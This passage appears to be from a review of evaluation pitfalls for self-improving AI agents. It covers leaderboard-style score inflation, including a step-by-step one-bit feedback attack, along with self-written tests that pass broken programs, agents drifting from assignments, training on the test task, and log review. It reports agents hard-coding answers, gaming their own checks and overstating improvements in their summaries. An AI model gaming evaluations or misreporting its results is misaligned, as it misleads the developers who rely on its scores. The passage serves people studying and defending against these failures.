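Gallego also proves two theorems about such loops, and has checked the proofs by computer, taking two standard inequalities as given. The upper limit uses the counting argument for one-bit replies. If the agent has received *k* bits of feedback about *N* randomly drawn items, and scores span a range *B*, then with probability 1 − *β* no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

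*r* = *B*√([(*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)] / (2*N*)).

The possible inflation grows with the square root of *k*/*N*, as it did in the leaderboard attack with random guesses. For ten rounds of one-bit feedback on three settings, the limit on inflation is 133% of the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings with one-bit feedback, or about 67,000 with the detailed feedback the models received.

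The other theorem shows that one bit per round is enough to cause inflation at this rate. Suppose a program can tell which of many equally common groups an item belongs to, and can do better on one group by doing worse on another. In any pair of groups, one will usually have a few more items in the test set by chance. The agent submits a candidate that favours group A over group B, and the reply shows which group is larger in the test set. It repeats this for every pair, then builds a final candidate that favours the larger group in each pair. The measured score goes up, but the true score stays the same because every gain comes with an equal loss in the population.

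In the running example, 200 rounds would cover 200 pairs, or 400 groups of about five items each. Gallego's simulations imply that the attack would inflate the score by about a quarter of the shift the agent can produce within a group. A shift of 5 points would raise the score by about 1.3 points, and the most extreme shift, from a 50% pass rate to 100% or 0%, would raise it by about 12.5. The attack needs about 100 replies of "better", so a cap of seven improvements would stop it early.

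A program that hard-codes individual cases gains very little when no single case is likely enough to be worth including. Gallego also proves this, but the proof doesn't cover programs that sort cases into broad ranges or exploit the statistics of the data. Guarding against those programs requires fresh data that differs in ways the agent had no reason to expect.

### Tests the agent writes itself

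Software agents often write their own tests and keep any change that passes, so the tests change along with the software they measure. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each model could revise both its programs and its tests over ten rounds. Every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the tests its model had written, yet 15 of the 35 played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on its own tests for all five games, but in actual play its Pong program lost by the maximum 21 points and its Seaquest program scored zero.

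This can happen without deceit, because an agent that misunderstands the game will write a program and a test with the same misunderstanding. Some agents found a good strategy and later deleted it because their tests had also changed and no longer detected the loss.

Rules about the tests didn't fix this. On the game Breakout, one rule allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and another required the program to beat a trivial opponent. Each rule led to worse play than no rule for four of six models, though the differences are noisy with three runs per model.

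The proposed remedy, SEAL, lets the agent keep its own tests but adds a hidden audit that compares each new program with the current one. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change. All six models did better with SEAL than without protection, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0, but those runs didn't all have the same number of attempts. In a comparison with equal attempts, the average was 7.7 without protection, 15.4 with SEAL, and 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the old version. So most of the gain in that comparison came from being able to return to an earlier program, and the hidden audit added only 1.5 points.

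The audit can also be wrong. In one run it accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL tolerates small losses, which can add up because it compares each new version only with the current one. If the tolerance were 5%, ten successive losses of that size would remove 40% of the original performance.

Self-written tests are weak in ordinary programming as well. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests for 165 applications from a description, and the best agent's tests caught 55% of the planted faults. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that self-written test suites also reject correct code, passing a correct human solution only 30% to 56% of the time. In *FeatureArc* (2026), code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when it had passed the agent's own final test, and 47.9% of the time when it had failed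 that test.

Sengupta has a partial solution for bug repairs. The model writes tests from the bug report and keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code, which gives an outside check that each test detects something. The system uses the held-out tests once, at the end. An agent building something new can't check its tests this way because it has no broken program to run them on.

An agent can also leave the tests alone and change the task. Shin told an agent to find a better way of tuning one forecasting method, without combining it with others. In the same instructions, Shin encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Run 2 drifted furthest from the assignment, giving up on tuning alone and building a different method, yet it did best on the holdout of later data. Run 3 stayed closest to the assignment and failed on that data. Locked files and a fixed scoring program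 can enforce part of an assignment, but enforcing a restriction such as "don't combine methods" requires a reader who understands what counts as combining.

### Training on the test task

Even an agent that never sees a test item can train on similar material. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models. With the same amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained all 56 on the same additional material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

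Memorising test items probably doesn't explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the usual format, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, the lead nearly vanished without the lettered options. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

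A holdout from the same source can't detect this, because its items have the same format. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) rewrote half the items of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, as new problems with the same logical structure. They then trained Olmo 3 on these problems with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves of MuSR, including the one they hadn't rewritten. In the running example, the search and sequestered scores would both rise by about 20 points, and the optimism gap would be zero.

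Three models still gained 10 to 11 points on the untouched half when the training data contained a more realistic share of such material. Standard filters for test items would rarely remove it. Combined, the filters the researchers tried caught 11% of the reworded duplicates for one coding benchmark and 0.6% for another.

The effect varies a lot, though. Training on rewritten items barely raised scores on a benchmark of logic puzzles. Training on rewritten items from MBPP, a coding benchmark, also raised scores on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. The evidence that MuSR gains are narrow is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the comparison benchmark and might have stayed there even if its reasoning had improved.

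Researchers disagree about whether training for the test task is cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say it is "not a malpractice". They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. A ban on training for the test task would be impossible to enforce, they argue, so evaluators should give every model the same preparation before comparing them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model may be useful even if it only does well on familiar kinds of problem, but want developers to disclose that limit when they report a score. Rank and colleagues were stricter and counted data aimed at benchmark items a model had failed as contamination. The monitor in Anthropic's August study also classified imitation of a benchmark's format as attempted cheating.

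Much of this disagreement is about what the score is supposed to show. Practising multiple-choice questions is ordinary training if the model will answer them for its users, but if the developer presents the score as evidence of better reasoning, the practice makes that claim misleading. In either case, an agent that was told not to imitate the benchmark has broken a rule.

Equal preparation can help separate the two. Suppose the base model scores 40% on the sequestered items and the agent's final model scores 53%. The developer trains both on the same large set of practice questions, and they score 51% and 54%. Standard practice material would account for about 10 of the 13 points the agent gained. The method doesn't erase every difference, since models trained with more computation stayed ahead in the study of 56 models. But it needs plenty of practice material for the task, and it doesn't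 show how the remaining 3 points will carry over to other work. An agent's idea that did well on one dataset can still fail at production scale, as happened with one at Anthropic.

### Records too long to read

Most of these remedies depend on somebody reading the logs. Fifty runs of 200 rounds each produce 10,000 rounds. At five minutes per round, a reviewer would need about 830 hours to read them all, or five months of full-time work.

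The agent's own summaries are a poor substitute. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of 119 existing runs. In a task where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the results they called improvements beat the run's best so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these claimed improvements. In a chip-design task, 29% of claimed improvements were real, as were 20% of the results agents had judged not to be improvements, so the agents' judgments carried little information.

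Reading a random sample misses rare events. If an agent cheated in five of its 200 rounds, a reviewer who read 20 at random would have a 41% chance of finding at least one. Reading 100 would raise the chance to 97%. A reviewer can work more efficiently by reading the final code and the changes the agent kept, usually about a dozen. But this misses a lucky re-run, which leaves no trace in the code.

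Another AI model can read the whole run. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, repeated scores from AI judges mostly agreed to within 0.1, but judges that agree can share a blind spot. Gallego's graders had to cite a specific piece of code or measurement for each verdict, so a person can check that evidence in minutes without reading the rest.

The easiest checks can be run without anyone reading the programs. Askarbekuly and colleagues found the hard-coded answers by counting six-digit numbers in the final programs, since every verse number has six digits. A short script can do this for 50 runs as easily as for one, but the check worked only because the researchers knew what a memorised answer would look like. If Codex had stored the same answers in a less recognisable form, the count would have been zero, and the researchers could have noticed the problem only by testing the programs on the held-out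 recordings.
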